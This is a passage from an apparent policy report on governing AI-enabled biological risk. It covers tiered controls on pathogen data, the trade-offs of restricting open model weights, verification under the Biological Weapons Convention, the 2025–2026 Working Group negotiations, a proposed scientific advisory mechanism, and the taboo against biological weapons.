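If small models are easy to rebuild, their training data may be easier to control. Biological data takes money and expertise to produce, whereas computing and code are widely available. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes this case and proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered from 0 to 4, according to how much the data could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model.

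| Level | Main control on access |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None required |
| BDL-1 | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Screening before access |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At the top two levels, scientists would bring their software to the data inside a secure computing system, and the system's operators would check any results before releasing them. Health researchers already use systems like this for patient records, though seldom to train large AI models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed governing some biological data the way institutions govern sensitive health records.

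The plan needs a great deal of cooperation. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and committees would review their decisions. An independent federal board would write rules binding both private companies and publicly funded laboratories. Congress would have to pay for secure computing that small laboratories could use. Other countries with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in the others.

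The main limitation of Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme is that it applies only to new data. Most of the data relevant to protein models is already public and can't be withdrawn. The scheme also assumes that dangerous abilities depend on particular kinds of data. If models can learn the same things from more ordinary data, the scheme will assign data to the wrong levels.

Maiwald and colleagues' experiment offers some support for that assumption, since their models did not readily make up for missing data on one group of viruses by learning from others. (Maiwald is also one of Bloomfield's co-authors.) But the same finding means that withholding data on only a few groups of viruses offers little protection against misuse involving the rest. According to NTI, how broad data controls need to be is a key open question.

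Wider controls would place a greater burden on researchers. American scientists already complain that committees can take months to grant access to human genetic data, sometimes for unclear reasons and with little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteeing deadlines and appeals, and lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a major outbreak. That exception is essential, but someone would have to apply it within days, while it was still unclear how serious the outbreak was.

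### Who bears the cost

Scientists outside the big companies would lose the most from a general restriction on releasing weights. They can examine and modify an open model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, and much safety research depends on this. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them. Restrictions would also protect the leading AI companies from cheaper competitors, which is a good reason for someone other than those companies to set the thresholds.

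Poorer countries have few alternatives to open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud-computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. A government without such hardware cannot train a leading model, but it can adapt a small open one to run on ordinary servers. If it had to use a foreign company's service instead, it would send its data abroad and be subject to that company's rules.

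Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that restrictions may push users towards services with less oversight. His evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions on useful technology. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because a ban that most users evade could still hinder the few who are dangerous, particularly if they lack skill or contacts.

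These drawbacks favor narrow restrictions. A model without knowledge of hazardous biology would serve a hospital or a tax office just as well, but a public health laboratory might need that knowledge. Vetted access could help the laboratory if reviewers were willing to trust institutions they had never heard of.

### What a delay is worth

Gomes doubts that any one country can contain open models, and the short lag between closed and open models supports his view. If American companies withhold their best weights while others publish theirs, they delay the spread of a capability by months. The delay would be longer if China also withheld its best weights. According to Outlook India, Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models.

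A short delay can still be valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access to some capability adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills 10 million people, until better defences are ready in three years. Delaying access by four months would remove a 1 in 3,000 chance of the outbreak, or about 3,300 deaths on average, but leave eight-ninths of the risk in place. If the capability made no difference to the risk, the delay would save no lives and would still have its drawbacks.

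The benefit therefore depends on whether the capability is dangerous and on what governments do in the meantime. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national system to detect outbreaks early, checks on DNA orders, and faster development of medical countermeasures. Most of this will take years. Four months is too short to build it from nothing, but could matter a good deal if the work is already under way.

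A delay also gives warning, because tests on a closed model show what open models may be able to do a few months later. Testing is currently too slow to make full use of this warning. By the time the Active Site trial's results came out in 2026, open models had roughly caught up with the models tested, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Restricting new data could cause a longer delay than restricting weights, because anyone without access would have to repeat the experiments.

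## Checking that states comply with the Convention

Filters and withheld model weights do little to restrain a government that can train its own models and employ its own scientists. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) formally binds such a government, but it gives members no reliable way to check whether another member is complying. After four years of negotiation, members have five days of talks left to agree on how to start building one.

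### What members can do now

Each member state must outlaw biological weapons at home, but no outside body judges whether its laws are adequate. Members also exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants. The treaty itself does not require them. Giordano (2025) notes in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that their quality varies and that not every state takes part. No inspector checks the declarations against the facilities they describe, so a state can leave out whatever it wants to hide. The declarations still have some value, because a defector or a rival's intelligence service may later disprove a false one.

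In 2022 Russia used both of the treaty's complaint procedures, consultation under Article V and a request to the UN Security Council under Article VI, over laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. At the consultation, the United States and Ukraine answered that the work concerned public health and laboratory safety. More than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke stressed the importance of such work, according to the US State Department's account in Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, which the Council rejected. No independent team visited a laboratory at any point, so Russia could go on repeating the charge. An inspection system might therefore have helped the United States and Ukraine more than Russia.

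If somebody appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send experts from a standing roster to investigate without waiting for the Security Council, under an arrangement that dates from 1987. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked for a review of this mechanism, as Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported. They argued that nobody had updated the guidelines since 1990, apart from some technical annexes in 2007, according to the Chinese news report *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026). The complaint is fair, but a review would also give states that dislike independent investigations a chance to add conditions. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so it does not apply to a secret programme that may run for decades without using any.

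The World Health Organization and its counterparts for animals and food can help explain a strange outbreak. However, *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that their advice is not a finding on whether a state has complied. The BWC's support unit in Geneva has four staff, one in a post that members have funded only until 2027.

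### The protocol that failed

Members tried to negotiate inspections in the 1990s, when they set up the Ad Hoc Group to write a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the group had a draft that required declarations and provided for visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that summer, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk.

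The visits could be both too weak and too intrusive, as these objections claim. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn a good deal about how the company makes its vaccine but very little about what its owners intend.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one state's refusal could stop it. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) that some delegates wanted to continue anyway. They might have finished a protocol without the United States, the country with the largest biotechnology industry. It is unclear whether the United States would have joined later.

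Verification then stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2021 the United States proposed a group to consider measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported, a phrase that does not include the word "verification". A year later, the members agreed at a conference to create the present Working Group. Accusations between states had blocked the conference's usual article-by-article review of the treaty, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva.

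### What an inspector could find out

A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and compare the total with the records. This does not work in biology because living agents multiply. A laboratory may lawfully keep a small sample that could later be grown into a large quantity, and a state with a large quantity can destroy it before inspectors arrive.

Compliance is also hard to check because the general purpose criterion makes legality depend on what the owner intends. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving hostile intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness. It would keep the definition of a biological weapon, which NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) would change, and have states look at indicators of technical risk, oversight by those in charge, negligence and transparency. The International Science Council's *Strengthening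 compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) takes a similar view of older methods, describing lists of pathogens and visits to facilities as increasingly inadequate.

Inspectors can check whether a plant's equipment, stocks and staff fit the peaceful work its owners have declared. They cannot observe the plant's purpose, so a false declaration is much easier to prove than a hostile intention.

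Several weak signs can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious site in 100 belongs to a weapons programme. Inspectors find unexplained equipment, which is five times as likely at a weapons site as at an innocent one. They also find undeclared links to the army, which are four times as likely, and a false statement about the site's past, which is ten times as likely. If the signs are independent, the chance that the site belongs to a programme rises from 1 per cent to about 67 per cent. That would justify a demand for more access but not punishment, because about one in three sites with these signs would be innocent. In practice the signs would not be fully independent, so together they would prove less than this.

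Inspectors would have better tools today than in 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, mentions open-source evidence and microbial forensics, which traces where a microbe came from. He also finds a gap between what is technically possible and what governments will accept. If full inspections prove politically impossible, Giordano suggests voluntary visits by other states' experts and a standing technical panel for disputed questions. These measures would be easier to agree on, but states with nothing to hide are the most likely to volunteer.

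### Washington's AI proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who follow the treaty, because the US government had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged treaty members to use the political opportunity and worry less about the details of the proposal.

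There were few details. The following month the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop modern tools, especially AI, for enforcement and verification. In December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno suggested using AI to help states complete their declarations, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper.

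The uses DiNanno listed are reasonable. Software could translate the declarations, compare them with published research and identify what is missing, which four people cannot do for almost every country. However, as *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues, such a system could improve how members compare information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

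The system would also raise false alarms, as a chatbot's classifier does, because nearly all the biology it examined would be innocent. A mistaken accusation against a country does more damage than a mistaken flag on a customer's account. The system would rely largely on what states chose to publish, and Giordano warns that a cheat could adapt the same algorithms to defeat the monitoring. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, wants any such modernisation to reinforce confidence and cooperation, but Russia and Iran seem unlikely to trust a system that Washington operated.

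### Inspection as disruption

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks inspections are worth having even if they never catch anyone. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that the mere prospect of an inspection or police search can make a programme's managers stop work, move equipment, and perhaps destroy documents and part of their stock. Such disruption would set back any weapons programme, but she expects it to hurt a biological one more because biological agents are sensitive to changes in their surroundings.

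Inspections can hinder a hidden weapons programme even if inspectors never find it. For example, if a country had 200 sites where a programme could be hidden, and inspectors made two trips a year and visited five different sites each time, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the right site in any year. They would more likely than not miss it for ten years. But the programme's managers would not know which sites the inspectors would choose, because inspectors would name them only on arrival. If the managers shut down for a month around each trip, they would lose a sixth of their working time even if no inspector visited their site.

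Iraq is the obvious test case. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors with very broad rights of access. Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons that year, before the inspectors could find them, which is the behaviour that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. It denied until 1995 that it had ever made such weapons. It kept its main production plant by passing it off as an animal-feed factory, and the inspectors had the plant demolished only in 1996. The threat of inspection therefore seems to have led Iraq to destroy its stock within months, but the inspections took four years to force an admission.

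This supports her claim about intrusive inspections, but BWC inspections would probably be much milder. The inspectors in Iraq were backed by a ceasefire agreement, severe trade sanctions and the threat of bombing, and it is difficult to separate the effect of the inspections from the effects of these pressures. BWC inspectors would come by consent, probably with advance notice and with limits on what they could see. Aum feared the Japanese police, who were not treaty inspectors. The Soviet programme is perhaps better evidence for her claim than Iraq, though only as a contrasting case. For most of its existence it faced no prospect of foreign inspection, and it grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

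The threat of an inspection is most disruptive to a large weapons programme, which has many people to send home and a lot of equipment to move. A small programme can stop and restart more easily, so if AI allowed a state to do the same work with fewer staff, the threat would disrupt it less. Inspections would also take working time from laboratories that comply with the Convention, and far more of these would be inspected than laboratories that violate it.

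### What the Working Group has agreed

The Working Group's mandate covers seven topics:

- peaceful cooperation and aid
- developments in science and technology
- declarations and other forms of transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and their enforcement
- help for a state facing a biological attack
- the treaty's institutions and finances

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, set up a further group to work out concrete verification measures, so inspections would not begin soon. That group would consider on-site inspections, remote monitoring, compulsory declarations, ways of investigating an allegation quickly, and whether to create a permanent organisation. States could volunteer to hold trial inspections with industry. To strengthen the existing declarations, the draft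 proposes training officials to complete them and reviewing the forms every five years. It would also increase the support unit from four staff to seven.

The further group would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. AI models will go through many generations by then. In August, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who chairs the Working Group, warned that it might have to find measures the 2027 conference could put into effect at once.

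CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports clear agreement that the further group should exist. Agreement on the rest has come slowly. By December 2025, diplomats had accepted about half the draft in formal meetings. Including passages accepted only in informal talks, the share reached 75 per cent in February 2026 and 93.5 per cent by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

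The draft is further from adoption than that last figure suggests. On the first day of the August session, delegations publicly objected to passages they had accepted in private, and Meyer adjourned early, telling them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. Even the green text is provisional, since any state may withdraw its agreement if the whole report fails. Diplomats also tend to settle the easy passages first, so those still open are likely to be harder.

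The consensus rule gives every delegation a veto. If 100 delegations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 100 would accept it only about 37 per cent of the time. Real delegations influence one another, and many will drop an objection to avoid standing alone. The rule therefore favours delegations that don't mind being the only objector, and those that would be content with no agreement.

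### Who is holding out for what

According to Guthrie's reports, Iran and Russia are the two delegations that have objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions. Their ministers met the week before the August session and promised closer cooperation, including on the BWC. But the United States has also held up passages that most others wanted, and some of the disputes are much older than the Working Group.

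States disagree about whether verification has to be legally binding. Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2025), called a binding instrument "indispensable" and blamed the United States for obstructing one in 2001. In August the American delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the draft. Some other delegations think a mixture of binding and voluntary measures could work. Iran's position is stronger on the merits, because a state with a secret programme can decline a voluntary visit. The position is also convenient for Iran, which knows the United States is unlikely to agree.

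Members have also argued over which parts of the treaty to verify. The United States wanted to limit checks to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Several delegations wanted to include other prohibitions, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. In August a Dutch diplomat proposed wording based on Article I for what the new group might examine, covering banned activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The delegations accepted it, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The wording seems closer to the American view, though the new group could reopen the argument.

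The dispute over Article X is about trade. Iran regards sanctions against it as a breach of the promise to cooperate, and wants any new cooperation scheme to have the power to address them. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested after the August session. On the last day, delegations could not agree whether a sentence about national export rules should mention Article X by name. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted the reference, while the United States, France, Germany and Japan opposed it. The wording matters because a state that had been refused a sale could later quote it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees export controls as another way of disrupting a programme, and on that view a concession on this point could do more harm than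 good.

Russia's objections are mostly about procedure. For three years running, it has disputed how observers may take part in the annual meeting of member states. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that the dispute reduced a three-day meeting in December 2025 to one day of formalities, and that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia. In August, Russia accepted one paragraph on condition that the annual meeting had no role in it. If only the five-yearly review conferences can take decisions, a dispute at one of them could stall the treaty's new bodies for years. Russia has also pressed for states to declare the military laboratories they run abroad, which would heavily affect the United States.

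The United States has objected to letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for peaceful cooperation. Every other delegation that spoke on this favoured a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands indicated it would probably not contribute if the EU could not. The fund matters to verification because many poorer countries want something in return for accepting inspections.

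Declarations caused less trouble than expected. When the Peruvian facilitator proposed a compromise on them, the United States and Iran both asked for more time, then accepted a revised version that afternoon. Attacks on declared facilities may be a harder problem. Bahreini said that in June 2025 Israel had attacked biological and public health facilities that Iran had declared, and Iran has since proposed a ban on such attacks. Whether or not his account is accurate, a government that thinks a declaration could help an enemy choose targets has a reason to declare less.

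### The December session

The Working Group will hold its tenth and final session in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The annual meeting of member states will follow on 14–16 December. If the Working Group adopts its report, the 2027 review conference will still have to approve the recommendations, again by consensus.

Failure would probably do more than delay an agreement. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, credited it with ending a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a UN transcript. He told the August session that he was still optimistic but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates already wonder whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no clause on peaceful cooperation to argue over. The Protocol would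 suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it gives no basis for checking whether a state is making them.

### What reaches small groups

Even under a strong verification system, inspectors would visit places that governments own or license, which would leave out a cult's laboratory or a lone biologist's spare room. The BWC applies to private people only through each member's own laws.

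The Security Council tried to fill this gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the BWC, to adopt and enforce controls that stop non-state actors from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Giordano describes it as a partial remedy. It requires states to strengthen their laws and regulations but does not specify how to govern a laboratory, and states have implemented it unevenly. An attacker can look for the country with the weakest rules, so a few gaps matter more than the average level of compliance.

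Giordano proposes specific benchmarks for licensing laboratories and enforcing the rules, with help for countries that cannot afford to meet them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants more aid under the resolution, mainly for export controls. The Working Group's 2025 draft is weaker than either proposal. It mostly says that states "should be encouraged" to update their laws, and offers the support unit's help to those that ask.

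National law cannot do much to deter someone who expects to die or never to be caught. Its main value is that it lets police act early. Aum's members had reason to fear a police raid before any treaty body had heard of the group. Good law can also cover insiders whom international inspections would miss, such as a scientist lawfully employed in a government laboratory. The same laws affect how useful a company's monitoring of its chatbot is. When Anthropic reports a suspicious group of users to a government, the police can do little unless preparing a biological weapon is a crime in that country.

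## Scientific review under the Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) could soon have a standing scientific panel if the 2027 review conference approves the Working Group's report. The panel would assess new science and advise member states on what it means for the treaty. Inspections would still need years of further talks.

The Convention's general purpose criterion already covers weapons made with new technology, but scientific review helps governments apply the ban. A government that doesn't know what an AI design tool can do will struggle to decide which research to oversee, or whether another government's explanation of its research makes sense.

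Article XII requires members to consider new science when they review how the treaty is working. They have done this mainly at review conferences, held about every five years. The last one opened in November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members have also tried meeting more often, and the United Nations (2019) lists a two-day expert meeting on science for each year from 2018 to 2020. The International Science Council (2025) wants a dedicated body to assess new developments continuously, instead of occasional panels and papers from individual governments. Countries with few specialists would gain most, because they now depend on what better-equipped governments choose to tell them.

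Frederico Meyer, who chairs the Working Group, opened its August 2026 session by citing the viruses that researchers had designed with AI. He warned that such capabilities might outpace states' ability to understand how to govern them, according to CBW Events.

### Two bodies and some temporary groups

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 describes a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism with two permanent bodies. Every member state could nominate one expert to the larger body, the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics at two three-day meetings and produce findings and recommendations. The review conference would choose the committee from governments' nominees.

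Every country can take part in the Review Group, while the smaller committee can do more detailed work. If all 189 members on the UN's list sent an expert and the Review Group met for six hours a day, each expert would have less than eight minutes to speak all year. CBW Events reported that members agreed in February 2026 to pay the costs of the committee's experts from regular dues, so that scientists from poor countries could afford to attend.

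For subjects that need more specialised knowledge, the draft allows temporary working groups of up to 15 people, who could include scientists from universities and companies. The chair would propose a group in writing, and it would go ahead unless a government objected by a deadline. Diplomats call this a silence procedure. In August, when delegations discussed using it for a cooperation fund, some complained that it can hide who objected, according to a United Nations transcript.

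Governments would nominate the experts, but the experts would serve in a personal capacity and could record minority views in their reports. The mechanism could only advise, and the draft says explicitly that the mechanism would have no authority over policy.

### What delegates settled in August

The main dispute over the science mechanism in August was about how often it should report to states. Russia wanted the reports to go to the review conferences, because Article XII assigns the review of science to them. Britain replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the advice. Panama and Singapore also wanted annual reports, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. The next day delegations agreed that the Review Group would report to member states annually and that the review conference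 would receive a five-year compilation.

They also agreed on the paragraph about temporary groups, another about which topics the Review Group may discuss, and several about who sits on the Reporting Committee and how to replace a member who leaves. These paragraphs, like the rest of the draft, are provisional.

Delegations did not settle whether the mechanism's decisions need consensus or what role the annual meeting of member states should play. The meeting's role matters because members have agreed to receive a report every year but have not agreed that any meeting will discuss it.

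The United States was the only country to reject wording on regional and gender balance among the experts. Uganda's delegate replied that Uganda has many outbreaks and should not be absent when others discuss them, according to the United Nations transcript of the final meeting. This argument is practical as well as about fairness, since a committee without people who regularly handle outbreaks would know less about them.

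Delegations spent much of one afternoon debating whether experts should have to declare conflicts of interest. Russia argued that this was unnecessary because the nominating government vouches for its expert. It also feared that others would use groundless accusations to block experts. India suggested making the declarations voluntary. Meyer asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether anyone would blame the expert's government. Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review that expert's membership. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has made such declarations himself and says that experts take them seriously because a false one could damage their reputation and future funding.

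Declarations of interest would be especially useful when the subject is AI, because some of the people who know most about a new model work for the company that sells it. The review would lose their knowledge if it excluded them, while a declaration would let readers consider their employment when judging their advice.

### Why the science body depends on an aid deal

The 2022 conference called for a second mechanism, to promote cooperation in the peaceful use of biology under Article X. In the October draft, this mechanism has an advisory group open to all members, a steering group of 20 states, and a voluntary fund for projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. Developing countries have sought something similar since the protocol talks of the 1990s.

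In August, negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the decisions founding the two mechanisms would mirror each other. CBW Events took this as a sign of how closely delegations connect the mechanisms politically. According to a United Nations transcript, the French delegate noted that the two have similar decision-making rules. The dispute over consensus therefore affects both.

The link gives each side something to trade. A country that mainly wants equipment and training has little reason to approve the science body first and hope for the rest later. India's delegate, who was helping to broker the cooperation text, told the meeting that delegations could not give way on one issue without knowing what they would get on others. According to another United Nations transcript, Meyer reminded them that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The quarrel over export restrictions could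 therefore hold up the science body, even though every member accepted the idea of such a body in 2022.

The draft also asks the cooperation steering group to work with the science mechanism to find discoveries that could lead to joint projects. A government that receives both warnings and useful research from the experts has more reason to keep funding them.

### The chemical weapons board

Meyer based the mechanism's reporting powers on those of the Scientific Advisory Board under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The board is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out that treaty. UNIDIR (2026), reporting on a discussion among specialists during the August session, notes that the board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. The OPCW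 has no counterpart to the BWC's proposed Review Group, in which every country could have an expert.

The board's experience is relevant to two of the August disputes. Speakers at the UNIDIR event said that recording dissent in a report is often more useful than hiding it. Experts who disagree about AI could all accept a report that describes their disagreement accurately. Panama pointed out that the chemical board, under its rules, already asks any member with a conflict of interest to step back from the work concerned. Poland's delegate, citing experience of the board, reported never having seen a state misuse those rules to challenge a member's impartiality.

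The board has also set up a temporary working group on AI. Chemistry faces a similar problem, since software can suggest new toxic molecules as well as new medicines. Much of the group's work should be useful to the BWC, though chemists cannot determine how much AI helps people who work with living agents.

The organisation around the board would be the hardest part for the BWC to copy. The OPCW has a director-general who can ask the board for advice and take its findings to an executive council that meets several times a year. The BWC has no executive council, and the October draft would enlarge its small support unit without adding anyone with a director-general's standing to act on the experts' advice.

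### Following one AI capability through the system

Starting the mechanism may be awkward. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) points out that under one proposal the mechanism's chair would have to compile a list of committee members before the conference had created it. But suppose the 2027 conference creates the mechanism and it is running normally by 2029. In April of that year, a company publishes tests showing that its new model diagnoses failed laboratory experiments as well as an experienced scientist.

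Under the October draft, a member state or the mechanism could propose the subject for study if it fits a broad theme set by the review conference. The timetable below uses the draft's schedule and assumes that the annual meeting stays in December and can assign topics.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2029 | The company publishes its results, after the Review Group has held its meeting for the year |
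| December 2029 | The annual meeting of member states approves the topic |
| By mid-March 2030 | The Review Group discusses it |
| Rest of 2030 | The Reporting Committee studies it at two meetings |
| December 2030 | Member states receive the findings, 20 months after publication |

Under the wording agreed in August, the committee reports through the Review Group, which could delay its findings. Germany had warned that, under a similar proposal, the committee might finish its work after the Review Group had met. If the findings had to wait for the group's next meeting, states would receive them in early 2031.

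Under favorable conditions, the mechanism could also be faster. If AI were already an assigned topic and the company published in January, before the Review Group met, states would hear in about 11 months. A temporary group might report in eight months if the committee proposed one soon after April, nobody objected and someone funded it.

AI companies release new models faster than any of these routes can deliver findings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor five months later. At that rate, a company would release four more models during the 20 months in the table. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, anyone could have downloaded a model of similar general ability well over a year before states received the findings.

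Governments could then act separately, because the draft allows the support unit to post findings online and send them to national contact points. A health ministry or AI regulator could use them at once. Acting together would take longer. If the annual meeting cannot take decisions, members would have to call a special conference or wait for the 2032 review conference, roughly three years after the company published. At either conference, they could record a shared understanding of what the treaty requires or change what states declare each year, but only if every member agreed.

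Because of the delay, a verdict on one model would be out of date by the time states received it, but a finding that AI can now replace much of a mentor's advice, and that inexperience is therefore a weaker barrier, could stay useful through several generations of models. States would do better to ask the experts which barriers are weakening, and for whom, than whether a particular product is safe. As Guthrie observes, the way officials put a question can strongly influence the advice they receive.

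The October draft's terms of reference give the experts no right to test a company's model, so for evidence they would depend on published results and whatever companies chose to share. They could draw on outside work such as RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which UNIDIR describes as grading AI-enabled biological tools by risk.

### Whether advice without power is worth having

Such a panel may change little. A government determined to build a biological weapon would ignore its reports, and a lone attacker would probably never read them. The states with the most advanced AI already have their own specialists. NTI cautions that new BWC bodies will matter only if members have the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

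Supporters can reply that states will not accept a common rule about a danger unless they broadly agree that the danger exists. This is especially true of the BWC, where any government that thinks others have exaggerated the danger can block a decision. Iran might see a warning about AI from the United States as an excuse to restrict trade, but it would find the same warning harder to dismiss if its own nominee had helped to write it. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) also calls for closer work between scientists and diplomats as a way to build trust.

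The treaty's history offers some support for both views. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX studied possible verification measures from a technical standpoint and agreed on a report. Member states used the report to launch the protocol negotiations, which might not have started without it. But the protocol failed once the United States rejected it, and the experts could do little to change what governments wanted.

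The science mechanism is therefore worth creating, particularly since its two permanent bodies would need only ten days of meetings a year. But it would be a poor reason to postpone other measures. Under the timetable above, a government that wanted to avoid regulating AI could say for most of two years that it was waiting for the experts' report.

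## Laboratory norms, gene-synthesis screening and export controls

However much AI helps design a biological weapon, someone with the skills and physical supplies still has to make it. Laboratory norms influence whether skilled people are willing to help. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and export officials can refuse to license a sale. These controls work the same way whichever AI model a person used, including a downloaded model that its developer can no longer control.

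### The taboo

A norm is a shared standard of how people ought to behave. Michelle Bentley, who teaches international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, calls the norm against biological weapons a taboo. In an essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an NTI collection edited by Nathan Paxton, she divides the taboo into three parts. People find disease repulsive as a weapon because it is invisible, invades the body and harms indiscriminately (disgust). They therefore reject anyone who would use it (stigma) and treat it as an exceptional danger, unlike ordinary weapons (which she terms fetishisation).

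A taboo against biological weapons could restrain a government because its leaders may find the weapons too repellent to consider. Leaders who do want them may fear condemnation, and so either hold back or hide the programme. Secrecy slowed the Soviet programme considerably. The taboo also limits who will help a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo chose its people for devotion over competence, and any group that most competent biologists would refuse to join has to do something similar. AI could weaken this effect by doing some of the work of the experts who refuse, and developers who train chatbots to refuse such requests are in a way restoring it.

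Bentley's evidence that the taboo matters is mostly historical. James Leonard, an American ambassador to the United Nations, said the United States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) to write a norm into law. The treaty's drafters described the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Governments that have pursued such weapons have often worked hard to hide them.

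This shows that diplomats wanted a norm and that governments expected exposure to harm them. It is weaker evidence that the norm stopped anyone. Some 20 or more states have probably had a programme since 1915, so disgust did not deter them all. Most had given up their programmes by the time they joined the BWC, but they may have done so because they thought the weapons were of little military use, as Cross and Carus would expect, rather than on moral grounds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in the same collection that the American programme lasted 27 years, cost an estimated $700 million and produced only a small arsenal of bombs.

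Realists, scholars who explain state behavior mainly by self-interest, make this objection in general terms. Bentley replies that some analysts think biological weapons have military value, so their uselessness cannot explain why states have not used them. But the explanation depends on what governments believed at the time, because a government that thought the weapons useless would have held back even if it was mistaken.

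She also suggests, as a thought experiment, that a strong enough taboo would make every other control unnecessary. That is true almost by definition, but creating one that strong is difficult. Her model is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose supporters wanted to stigmatise nuclear arms. She proposes similar measures for biology, such as educating policymakers, making public statements and punishing states that break the norm. The treaty is not yet an encouraging precedent, however, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

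Bentley's advice may also conflict with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. Bentley wants policymakers to reinforce the belief that biological weapons are an exceptional evil, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants officials to emphasise how difficult and unreliable the weapons are, so that terrorist groups lose interest. Officials can say both, but describing the weapons as exceptionally evil may attract people who want to horrify others, so emphasising the difficulty is probably safer for that audience.

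### Codes of conduct and the Tianjin guidelines

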